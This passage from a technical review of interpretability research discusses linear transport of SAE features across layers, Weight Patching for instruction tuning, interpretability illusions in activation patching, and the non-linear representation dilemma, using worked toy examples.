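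They then score the prediction feature by feature. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layer gives a direction $d_f$ for each feature $f$. The true value is $d_f^{\top} v_{l+k}$, the predicted value is $d_f^{\top} \hat{v}_{l+k}$, and the feature's $R^2$ measures how well the two agree. A high $R^2$ means that the stream transported the feature from the earlier layer, while a low one suggests that the layers in between synthesised it.

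The experiments used Gemma-2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and 250,000 tokens of text. Szablewski and Masiak scored about 5 per cent of each layer's features, preferring those with a coherent meaning and a clear effect on the output. They dropped features with an $R^2$ of −1 or below, the ones the map predicts worst, so the results are somewhat biased towards transport.

For layer 10, many features had an $R^2$ above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. Fewer did as the distance grew, and transport was less common in later layers even over short distances. Layer 21 was an exception to the decline with distance, since predictions of it were worst from ten layers earlier and improved from further back. Szablewski and Masiak don't explain why.

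### How much of the stream a linear map can predict

To find the best result any linear map could achieve, they first rescale both streams so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. They then pair directions in the earlier stream with directions in the later one, starting with the most strongly correlated pair. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation of pair $i$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions, a map of rank $r$ can explain at most

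$$R^2_{\text{ceiling}}(r) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i^2.$$

*Transport efficiency* is the fitted map's $R^2$, measured in these rescaled coordinates, divided by this ceiling. Between adjacent layers, efficiency rose almost linearly with rank and approached 1 near full rank. Over seven or ten layers, it levelled off at a lower rank and a lower efficiency.

The correlations also give an *effective dimension*, which Szablewski and Masiak use as the size of the linearly transported part of the stream:

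$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(\rho_i^2\right)^2}.$$

For layer 10, this was 2,198 when the map started one layer earlier, 1,453 over seven layers and 1,291 over ten.

Effective dimension measures how evenly the predictability is spread, not how strong it is. Four pairs with squared correlations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective dimension of 2, while four pairs with squared correlations of 0.1 each have an effective dimension of 4, even though a linear map would explain only a tenth of the variance. So an effective dimension of 2,198 does not mean that 2,198 directions pass through a layer unchanged. The high scores of individual features are better evidence of transport between nearby layers.

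Szablewski and Masiak also tested whether the model could work with the predicted states. They replaced the true stream with the operator's prediction, or with zeros for comparison, and measured the rise in log-perplexity, the model's average loss per token. When they edited five positions in each sequence of 256 tokens, maps over fewer than five layers raised log-perplexity by less than 1.2 per cent as much as zeros did, and the map over ten layers raised it by 7.1 per cent as much. When they edited every position, the figure for ten layers was at most 13.5 per cent.

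Zeros are a very weak baseline. The upper bound in this test, 12.4529, is the natural logarithm of 256,000, roughly the size of Gemma's vocabulary, so the zeroed model does no better than giving every token the same probability. If the unedited model had a loss of 3, and 13.5 per cent is a share of the distance from there to the upper bound, the edit would add about 1.3 to the loss and multiply perplexity by about 3.6. The test also replaces the whole vector, so it can't confirm the label of any particular feature. When it changes only five positions, later heads can still read the rest of the text from the unchanged positions.

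### Errors in both directions

For a single feature, the full-rank operator is a linear probe of the earlier state, $d_f^{\top}(Tv_l + b)$. A feature therefore counts as "transported" if it roughly meets the linear readout criterion at an earlier layer, at the same position.

A few invented cases show what this includes. Suppose the earlier stream at a position holds two independent bits, $p$ and $q$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The table gives the best possible $R^2$ over all inputs for a feature that appears there later.

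| Later feature | Best $R^2$ | Operator's label |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, left alone | 1 | transported |
| $p + q$ | 1 | transported |
| $p$ AND $q$ | 0.67 | unclear |
| $p$ XOR $q$ | 0 | synthesised |
| an independent bit copied from another position | 0 | synthesised |

Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge the problem in the second row and expect to undercount synthesised features, because their operators can't distinguish a feature that came from an earlier layer from a new linear combination of earlier features. A step from "Monday" to "Tuesday" would also count as transport, since a linear map can perform it. The choice of sites determines how serious the error is. If the whole position is one site, a linear readout could already recover $p + q$ there, so it is reasonable to call the sum transported. If each feature is a separate site, neither earlier feature determined the sum on its own,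 so some component had to compute it.

The last row shows the opposite error, in which a plain copy gets the same score as XOR. Szablewski and Masiak fitted only same-position maps, which they say may miss information that attention brings from other tokens. In the name circuit, an operator fitted at "to" could recover little of "Mary" before the name movers act, so "Mary" would count as synthesised. So would the passage's language when attention gathers it at the query position midway through Qwen. Because the two errors work in opposite directions, the number of synthesised features may be higher or lower than the number the layers compute.

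Another limit is that Szablewski and Masiak scored each feature only on tokens where it was active, so $R^2$ measures how well the map predicts a feature's strength once it is present. An MLP could determine whether the feature appears at all, and $R^2$ would not reflect this.

### Whether features persist from layer to layer

If the stream mostly carries features forward unchanged, the same features should describe a token at many layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tested this by training a single sparse autoencoder on activations from every layer, mainly in Pythia models. They found that on a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

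They measured this by the variance of the layers at which a feature is active, weighted by how strongly it is active at each layer. A feature active only at layer 4 has a variance of 0, and one equally active at layers 3 and 5 has a variance of 1. A feature's variance on a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of its variance over all tokens.

Content could stay in the stream while its direction changes, which would make one feature look like several. To allow for this, Lawson and colleagues used the Tuned Lens to translate each layer into coordinates closer to those of the final layer. Features then lasted slightly longer on single tokens, but the overall pattern remained. The autoencoder's design may contribute to this pattern. In the main experiments, it kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature could drop out because others had grown stronger, even if it was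 still in the stream.

Other researchers train a separate autoencoder at each layer and match features across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares feature directions and counts a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more as a match, a loose standard. In GPT-2 small, 86.8 per cent of layer 0 features had no match in layer 1, but only 16.0 per cent of layer 1 features had no match in layer 2. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were 82.8 and 51.9 per cent, then below 5 per cent in later layers.

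*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports the opposite trend with a much stricter standard, a correlation of at least 0.95. More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80 per cent in later layers.

The threshold explains part of the difference, but the two comparisons also measure different things. Cho and colleagues matched directions, which is weak evidence of relaying because relaying concerns values, and a direction can stay in use while its value on each token changes. Suppose heads in layers 19 and 20 both use one direction for "the next word is Mary", but on different tokens. The direction then appears in both layers, although no value has passed between them. Such reuse would also explain why Szablewski and Masiak found less transport in the later layers of Gemma-2 2B, where Cho and colleagues found the best matches.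 Lawson and colleagues' result fits too, since their features were active at many layers across many tokens, but usually at only one layer for any given token.

Even the directions may be less stable in Gemma than the matches suggest. Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of each layer's features with those of the next layer, on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same subspace. After the first few layers, the average score was 0.92 in GPT-2 small but only 0.51 in Gemma-2 2B.

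Matching directions can also miss a feature's causes. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how layer 8 of Pythia-160M builds new features. They looked for cases in which a feature already in the stream and a feature of the MLP's output together predicted a feature after the layer. Removing the MLP feature changed the later feature by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In 88.0 per cent of those, the later feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both features that had predicted it. In a partial check on Gemma-3 4B, the share was 53.6 per cent.

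A feature that looks new may therefore depend on an old one. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the old feature instead, which strongly changed the MLP feature in 91.9 per cent of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs. They did not remove both features in one test, so the evidence that the two act jointly comes mostly from how often they occur together.

Sorting features by similarity alone can also mistake a copied feature for a new one. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) labels a feature "newborn" if it resembles the output of attention or the MLP but nothing in the previous stream. Including attention's output improves on same-position maps because it can reveal that a feature arrived through attention. But a name that an attention head copied from another token would still count as newborn.

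### Rewriting between adjacent layers

Some features may be short-lived because the next layer removes them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream. In five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so a shared influence on both layers can't fully explain the effect.

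The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer of Llama 3.1 8B by a linear map and examined the main directions in which the previous layer had written. The map almost completely reversed one group of directions and strengthened a smaller group by about half. They suggest, but did not test, that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. If they are right, some features disappear because the model has removed them as wrong rather than recoded them for later use.

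A linear map can learn to reproduce regular cancellation of this kind, so it can predict an adjacent layer well even where that layer rewrites much of its input.

Separating the predictable part of a layer from the rest still has practical value. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted similar maps between selected layers and trained each later autoencoder only on what the map failed to predict. They replaced the stream at four layers of Pythia-1.4B with the autoencoders' reconstructions. Their autoencoders recovered less of the raw variance than ordinary ones (78 to 86 per cent, compared with 82 to 90), but preserved the model's predictions better when every autoencoder received clean activations. When errors could build up from layer to layer, they did better only with 160 or more active features per layer. These results show that ordinary autoencoders use capacity on redundant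 content, but not that a layer computed the unpredicted part, which also includes whatever attention brought from other positions.

### Copying weights instead of activations

Sun and colleagues' method, Weight Patching, uses a base model and a version of it that further training has made better at following instructions. They give both models the same prompt, copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and check whether this restores the internal state for following the instruction.

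They first have to define that state. They run the tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters, and average the difference in the residual stream at a chosen position. This gives a direction $u$. They choose the layer at which adding $u$ to the base model best restores the behaviour, and call this point the anchor. Let $F(M)$ be the similarity between model $M$'s state at the anchor and $u$. The score for component $c$ is the average over prompts of

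$$E_w(c) = \frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{c}) - F(M_{\text{base}})}{F(M_{\text{tuned}}) - F(M_{\text{base}})},$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{c}$ is the base model with the tuned weights for $c$. A score of 0 means that the new weights made no difference, and 1 means that they closed the whole gap. The activation score, $E_a(c)$, uses the same formula, but the researchers insert the component's activation from the tuned model and leave the weights alone.

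In an invented example, tuning changes a neuron so that it writes 1 instead of 0 when the prompt asks for capitals. An unchanged head copies this value to the anchor. The neuron scores 1 on both measures. The head has an activation score of 1, because its output in the tuned model contains the new value, but a weight score of 0. A large activation score with a small weight score therefore suggests a carrier.

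Sun and colleagues found this kind of contrast in three pairs of Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used six types of instruction that a program can check, and examined the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B most closely. Activation scores were highest for heads in middle layers, and weight scores were highest for neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the top heads by activation score badly damaged performance, but restoring those heads in the base model helped little. Removing the top early neurons by weight score did more damage, and restoring them brought back more of the behaviour.

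The researchers also traced which neurons supplied the 20 heads with the highest activation scores. For the capitals instruction, the overlap with the neurons selected by Weight Patching was 0.775 for the best-matching head and 0.507 on average. Across all six instructions in the same model, these figures averaged 0.542 and 0.353. The overlap supports a link between the two groups, but the methods aren't independent because both rank neurons by how the same weight changes affect the same anchor.

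Exact patching is slow for individual neurons. In the 3-billion-parameter model it took about 25 hours, while a gradient-based approximation took 6 seconds and agreed on 80 per cent of the top 1,000 neurons. In the 13-billion-parameter model, exact patching took about 20 days and agreement fell to 49 per cent. Rankings that rely on the approximation are therefore less certain in larger models.

### Sources, aggregators and executors

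Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons are sources of the instruction signal, middle-layer heads aggregate and route it, and later neurons execute it by turning it into words. To test the selected components, they restored only the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons in the base models. This recovered a substantial part of the lost ability, and components chosen by weight score consistently did better than those chosen by activation score.

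The method partly determines the order of the stages, because Sun and colleagues treat components before the anchor as possible suppliers and those after it as possible executors. They score the later components differently, by how close the base model's next-token predictions come to the tuned model's. The contrast between neurons and heads before the anchor is more informative, because either could have restored the same state.

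"Source" also has a narrower meaning here than it seems to. Sun and colleagues say that it is relative to the pair of models and to the size of the parts they exchange. In a variation on the invented example, both models already have a neuron that detects a request for capitals, but no head in the base model reads it. Tuning changes one head's query weights so that it attends to the neuron's output and copies it to the anchor. The head now has a weight score of 1 and the neuron has a score of 0. Weight Patching has correctly found what training changed, but the "source" it identifies is a relay, and it misses the neuron that does the computing.

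This could easily happen with the weights that Sun and colleagues exchanged. For each head, they copied the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads may share. Copying a head's weights can therefore change which positions it attends to and how it recodes what it reads. In the tuned model, the important heads did attend more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model. This could be due to their own query weights, or to earlier neurons changing the heads' input.

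Sun and colleagues ranked neurons using only the weights that determine how strongly each one activates, and recovered much of the full ranking. Using the output weights alone worked much less well. Tuning therefore seems to have changed when these neurons activate more than it changed what they write. A neuron that responds under new conditions may compute a new variable, or it may pass on a distinction that the base model already made.

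The single-component scores can also miss sources that work together. If a behaviour needs changes in both a neuron and a head, copying either one alone may restore nothing. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such dependence among the early neurons, where removing a fairly small group could make performance collapse although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

Researchers could test whether a high-scoring neuron computes the requested format by checking whether the base model already represents that format just before the neuron acts. Suppose that swapping the state before the neuron acts between prompts with different instructions transfers the format in the tuned model, and that a linear readout finds the format at the same place in the base model. Then tuning has probably changed how the network uses the format. If neither test succeeds until the neuron has written its output,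 the case that the neuron computes the format is much stronger.

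## Whether the shared stream and flexible alignments defeat the criteria

Comparing swaps before and after a component shows what that component added only if a successful swap means that the network normally uses the swapped values. A successful swap may not mean this, because a swap can work through activity that never occurs in ordinary runs, later components can make up for whatever a researcher changes, and an unrestricted alignment map can make almost any swap succeed.

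### How a swap can create a variable

Suppose a site has two coordinates. The first holds a variable that is either 1 or −1, but no later component reads it. The second is 0 on every input, although a later component would respond if it changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. In an ordinary run, neither carries the variable to the output.

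Take $(1,0)$ as the base state and $(-1,0)$ as the source state. Swapping the first coordinate has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping the second has none because both states have 0 there. Swapping along the diagonal gives

$$(1,0) + \tfrac12(-2+0)\,(1,1) = (0,-1).$$

The two states differ only in the first coordinate, but the diagonal swap spreads that difference over both. The second coordinate now holds −1, a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and the later component responds to it. The output changes as if the network had been using the variable at this site.

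Such a swap can get a perfect score. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and reads it out with weights $(0, 2, 1)$. Its output is $x$, which comes entirely from the third coordinate. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Swapping the third coordinate also gives 5, and the two swaps agree on every other pair of inputs.

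In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on its output. They still vary with the input, because the MLP reads the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLPs that sit between a component that writes a variable and one that reads it. A search through the layers could then find the variable in MLPs that neither compute nor relay it.

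### The layer 8 MLP in the name circuit

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that read their signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this MLP's hidden activations and another in the stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They swapped values between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original size. Above 100 per cent, the repeated name's logit is higher on average. The last column gives the share of swaps that changed the model's answer to the repeated name.

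| What was swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

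Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on a part that can't reach the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, whereas all three swaps in the stream had large effects. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, which can't have learned to pass on the names' order, and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

Alternatively, the MLP may contain the variable in two directions whose effects cancel. In the two-coordinate example, a swap along $(1,-1)$ gives $(0,1)$, the opposite of the first swap's effect, and swapping the whole site cancels both effects. Algebra can't rule this out. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely, because nearly exact cancellation would have to occur in many layers and because the misleading direction doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned.

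The same effect helps explain why editing a fact can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found single directions in MLPs that they could use to make the model name a different landmark's city, but this no longer worked when they removed the ignored part of the direction. They also showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble an intervention along one such direction. An edit can therefore open an unused path through an MLP whether or not the MLP stores the fact.

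### Why the stream is safer, and how far

A patch to the whole residual stream at a position replaces everything written there earlier, so none of that information can bypass the patch. Earlier information can bypass a patch inside an MLP, because the residual stream runs around the MLP.

Makelov and colleagues also looked for a subspace of the stream after layer 8 that no later component reads. They found none, because the queries of the heads in layers 9 to 11 together read all 768 dimensions. No direction there is strictly disconnected, so a misleading swap can't use such a direction, though it can inside an MLP.

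But a head can read a direction that doesn't affect the answer. To find a useful boundary, Makelov and colleagues used the 192-dimensional subspace that the three name movers' queries read. The direction found in the stream had 91 per cent of its length in this subspace, compared with about half for a random direction. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They calculated this second direction without using the model's answers. Both checks required them to know the circuit already.

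A patch at one position also leaves the other positions unchanged, so later heads can read the variable from them again. A successful patch of the stream shows that the value has arrived by that layer, but not which component wrote it. To identify the component, Makelov and colleagues traced what writes to their direction and found the S-inhibition heads.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations vary with the inputs, and that nothing makes this variation line up with what the next weights read. A genuine representation can therefore have a large part that those weights ignore, and removing that part can weaken the representation too.

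Wu and colleagues use the third coordinate of the toy network as their example, which both sides accept as the real carrier. It splits into a part that the readout ignores, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that the readout uses, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they swap along the second part alone, the output moves from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The real carrier fails the test because it keeps only a fifth of its effect.

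That result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction using a vector of length 1, and with that scaling the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say it would increase it. The example still exposes a weakness, because the misleading direction also passes after rescaling. The toy network has one output, so its readout uses only one direction, and removing the part of either candidate that the readout ignores leaves that same direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the real one does.

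The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2, a rotation that did this would have to mix the MLP's activations with the stream's, so the case against the MLP direction assumes that components are meaningful units. Asking which component computes a value requires the same assumption.

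Wu and colleagues also regard an accuracy of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any structure, and report accuracies of around 85 per cent in their own work on Alpaca, a language model. They are right that the MLP direction falls far short of the swap criterion. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. Three components that each removed half the logit difference would together reverse it. That is a good reason not to dismiss small effects, but it doesn't show that this one is genuine. A high threshold wouldn't catch every misleading direction either, since the one in the toy network scores 100 per cent.

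### When later components compensate

A patch or an ablation can also hide a component's role. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which normally inactive components took over when the researchers removed an earlier one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small do the same, so someone relying on ablation alone would conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Later layers may adjust to additions too, as Patrawala and colleagues found when they doubled one layer's contribution.

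Normalisation alone can hide the effect of removing a head. Suppose two heads each write $(3,4)$, and the readout divides the total by its length. The total, $(6,8)$, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. If a researcher removes one head, the remaining $(3,4)$ also becomes $(0.6,0.8)$, so the head appears to contribute nothing. Replacing its output with $(-3,4)$ instead gives $(0,8)$, which becomes $(0,1)$ and shows that the head can affect the readout.

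Swaps are not always enough, though. Suppose a variable $z$ is 1 or −1, and a head writes $m = z$ into an empty coordinate. A later backup component has its own copy of $z$ from another position. Under either of the rules below, the backup writes nothing in an ordinary run.

| Backup's rule | First head removed | First head's value reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Write $z$ if the coordinate is empty | answer unchanged | answer reversed |
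| Write whatever is missing, $z - m$ | answer unchanged | answer unchanged |

Under the first rule, the swap detects the head but ablation does not. Under the second, neither test detects it, because the output depends only on the backup's copy of $z$, even though the first head writes the entire value in every ordinary run. The head's coordinate then meets the information and linear readout criteria but fails the swap criterion. In such a network, the first head can reasonably be described as supplying the value and the backup as guaranteeing it, and no single test detects both roles.

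Researchers can reduce the problem by holding later components at their original outputs, as path patching does with heads, or by measuring the stream immediately after the component writes to it. Both methods measure the component's contribution before later components respond to it. But they also exclude later components that normally process the value, so a component that supplies an intermediate result may look unimportant.

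Another option is to swap a signal that reaches both the main components and their backups. Makelov and colleagues suggest that their trained direction in the stream worked better than the one based on the name movers' attention because it could also influence the backup name movers. Such a swap avoids the compensation, but it can't show which later heads did the copying.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

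The alignment maps so far have been linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it. The map may be any reversible function of a layer's state. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
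- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for at least one state.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random initial weights, if rounding is ignored. The third assumption can fail in principle, but they cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all their possible outputs in practice.

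The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first gives every state that occurs in ordinary runs a new code in which each coordinate alone identifies the state. This is possible because there are only countably many such states, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. Any variable can then be read from any coordinate.

A swap combines coordinates from different runs into a mixed code that usually has no state assigned to it. The map can compute the algorithm's answer and assign the mixed code to an unused state from which the network gives that answer. There are always enough unused states, because a small change to a state with a clear winning output doesn't change which output wins.

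For example, take the XOR network and an algorithm that first computes $u = a \text{ AND } b$, then answers 0 if $u = 1$ and $a \text{ OR } b$ if $u = 0$. Let the states at the two input positions, before any component has acted, have the codes $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$ for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first coordinate stands for $u$. Replacing the first coordinate for base 11 with that for source 00 gives $(1,4)$. The algorithm now has $u = 0$ and $a = b = 1$, so it answers 1. The map sends $(1,4)$ to a state that no input produces but that is very close to the state for 01, so the network's output also rounds to 1.

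The other mixed codes work the same way, so the algorithm scores 100 per cent, but the network doesn't follow it. One part of the MLP does compute AND, but replacing its value on input 11 with its value on input 00 gives an output of 2 instead of the 1 the algorithm predicts. The map places the AND in a layer where nothing has combined the bits.

### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In their first task, a three-layer MLP had to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The algorithm determined whether the vectors in each pair were equal, then compared the two results. Even with random weights, the MLP reached more than 80 per cent interchange intervention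 accuracy at its first layer.

The next test used the task with two names, in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's inner variable was the order in which the names recurred. With a non-linear map at the middle layer, untrained models of every size scored 100 per cent. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their scores were lower after training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these cases. These results suggest that the map itself can perform much of the computation.

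These results undermine the idea of *the first layer where the variable appears*. In the trained MLP, the equalities were much harder to find with linear maps in the third layer than in earlier ones, a pattern that seemed to locate the variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer and the pattern disappeared. The theorem even allows a researcher to choose the layer in advance, provided the algorithm's variables stay in order, in which case the "first layer" describes the researcher's choice.

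Limiting a site to one position gives some protection. No map can find at "Mary" that "John" will occur twice, because that information isn't there yet. At the end of a prompt, this protection may not last many layers. Softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so the final position could in principle distinguish most prompts after one layer of attention. Sutter and colleagues prove that inputs stay distinct across whole layers, but only conjecture that they do at one position.

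### What each remedy restores

Restricting alignments to linear maps rules out the invented alignment for AND. Suppose a swap acts along one direction in the two input coordinates, with entries $v_1$ and $v_2$, and let $t = (v_1+v_2)^2$. Swapping 00 into 11 leaves a total of $2-t$, which must be near 1 for the right answer, so $t$ must be near 1. But swapping 11 into 00 gives a total of $t$, which must be near 0 or 2, so no value of $t$ satisfies both conditions. Linear maps also tracked training better in Pythia-410M, with accuracy rising roughly in line with the model's own performance.

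Linear maps assume that the network stores its variables linearly, so a failure may mean only that the encoding is non-linear. A success isn't conclusive either, because the misleading direction in the layer 8 MLP was linear, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy on the task. Linear swaps do give a definite first site for $z$ in the XOR network, but it is the position after the head, before the MLP has finished the computation.

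*Tests on held-out inputs* catch maps that have memorised particular cases. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map succeeded on new examples that reused names from training, but its accuracy was low when the names were new too. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in something that a memorised map would rely on. Even such tests don't catch dormant directions. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and the misleading one still removed nearly half the logit difference. Held-out tests also don't distinguish the site of a variable from the site of a later copy, since both can generalise perfectly.

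*Limits on complexity* give a definite answer once a researcher has chosen the limit. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, while one- and two-layer maps became perfect only later. A researcher could therefore look for the first site at which a map within the limit works. For the readout of $z$ in the XOR network, that site is after the head if the map may use one ReLU step, and after the MLP if it may use none. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose the limit, and point out that researchers never settled the same question for probes.

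*Requiring the variable's inputs to align as well* doesn't restrict an unlimited map, because the theorem already aligns every variable in the algorithm, including the inputs to each one, and its construction makes them all respond correctly to swaps. The requirement is much more useful when combined with linear maps. The inputs should be separately swappable before the component acts. Afterwards, the result should be swappable in their place, and the direction that carries it should be one that the component writes and later components read. The layer 8 MLP direction fails the last condition because its most informative part never leaves the MLP.

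The layer 18 MLP that adds months in Llama-3.1-8B comes close to passing, since Feucht and colleagues could swap each of its inputs separately just before it and the answer just after it. This locates the computation more firmly than a single high score could, without requiring every earlier trace of the inputs to disappear. It also takes more work, because the researcher has to name the inputs, find a site for each, and check what writes and reads the result, all while assuming that the codes are linear. Even then, the computation may be located only to a range of layers, as it was when GPT-2 small added three numbers, and none of these remedies would narrow that range to a single layer.
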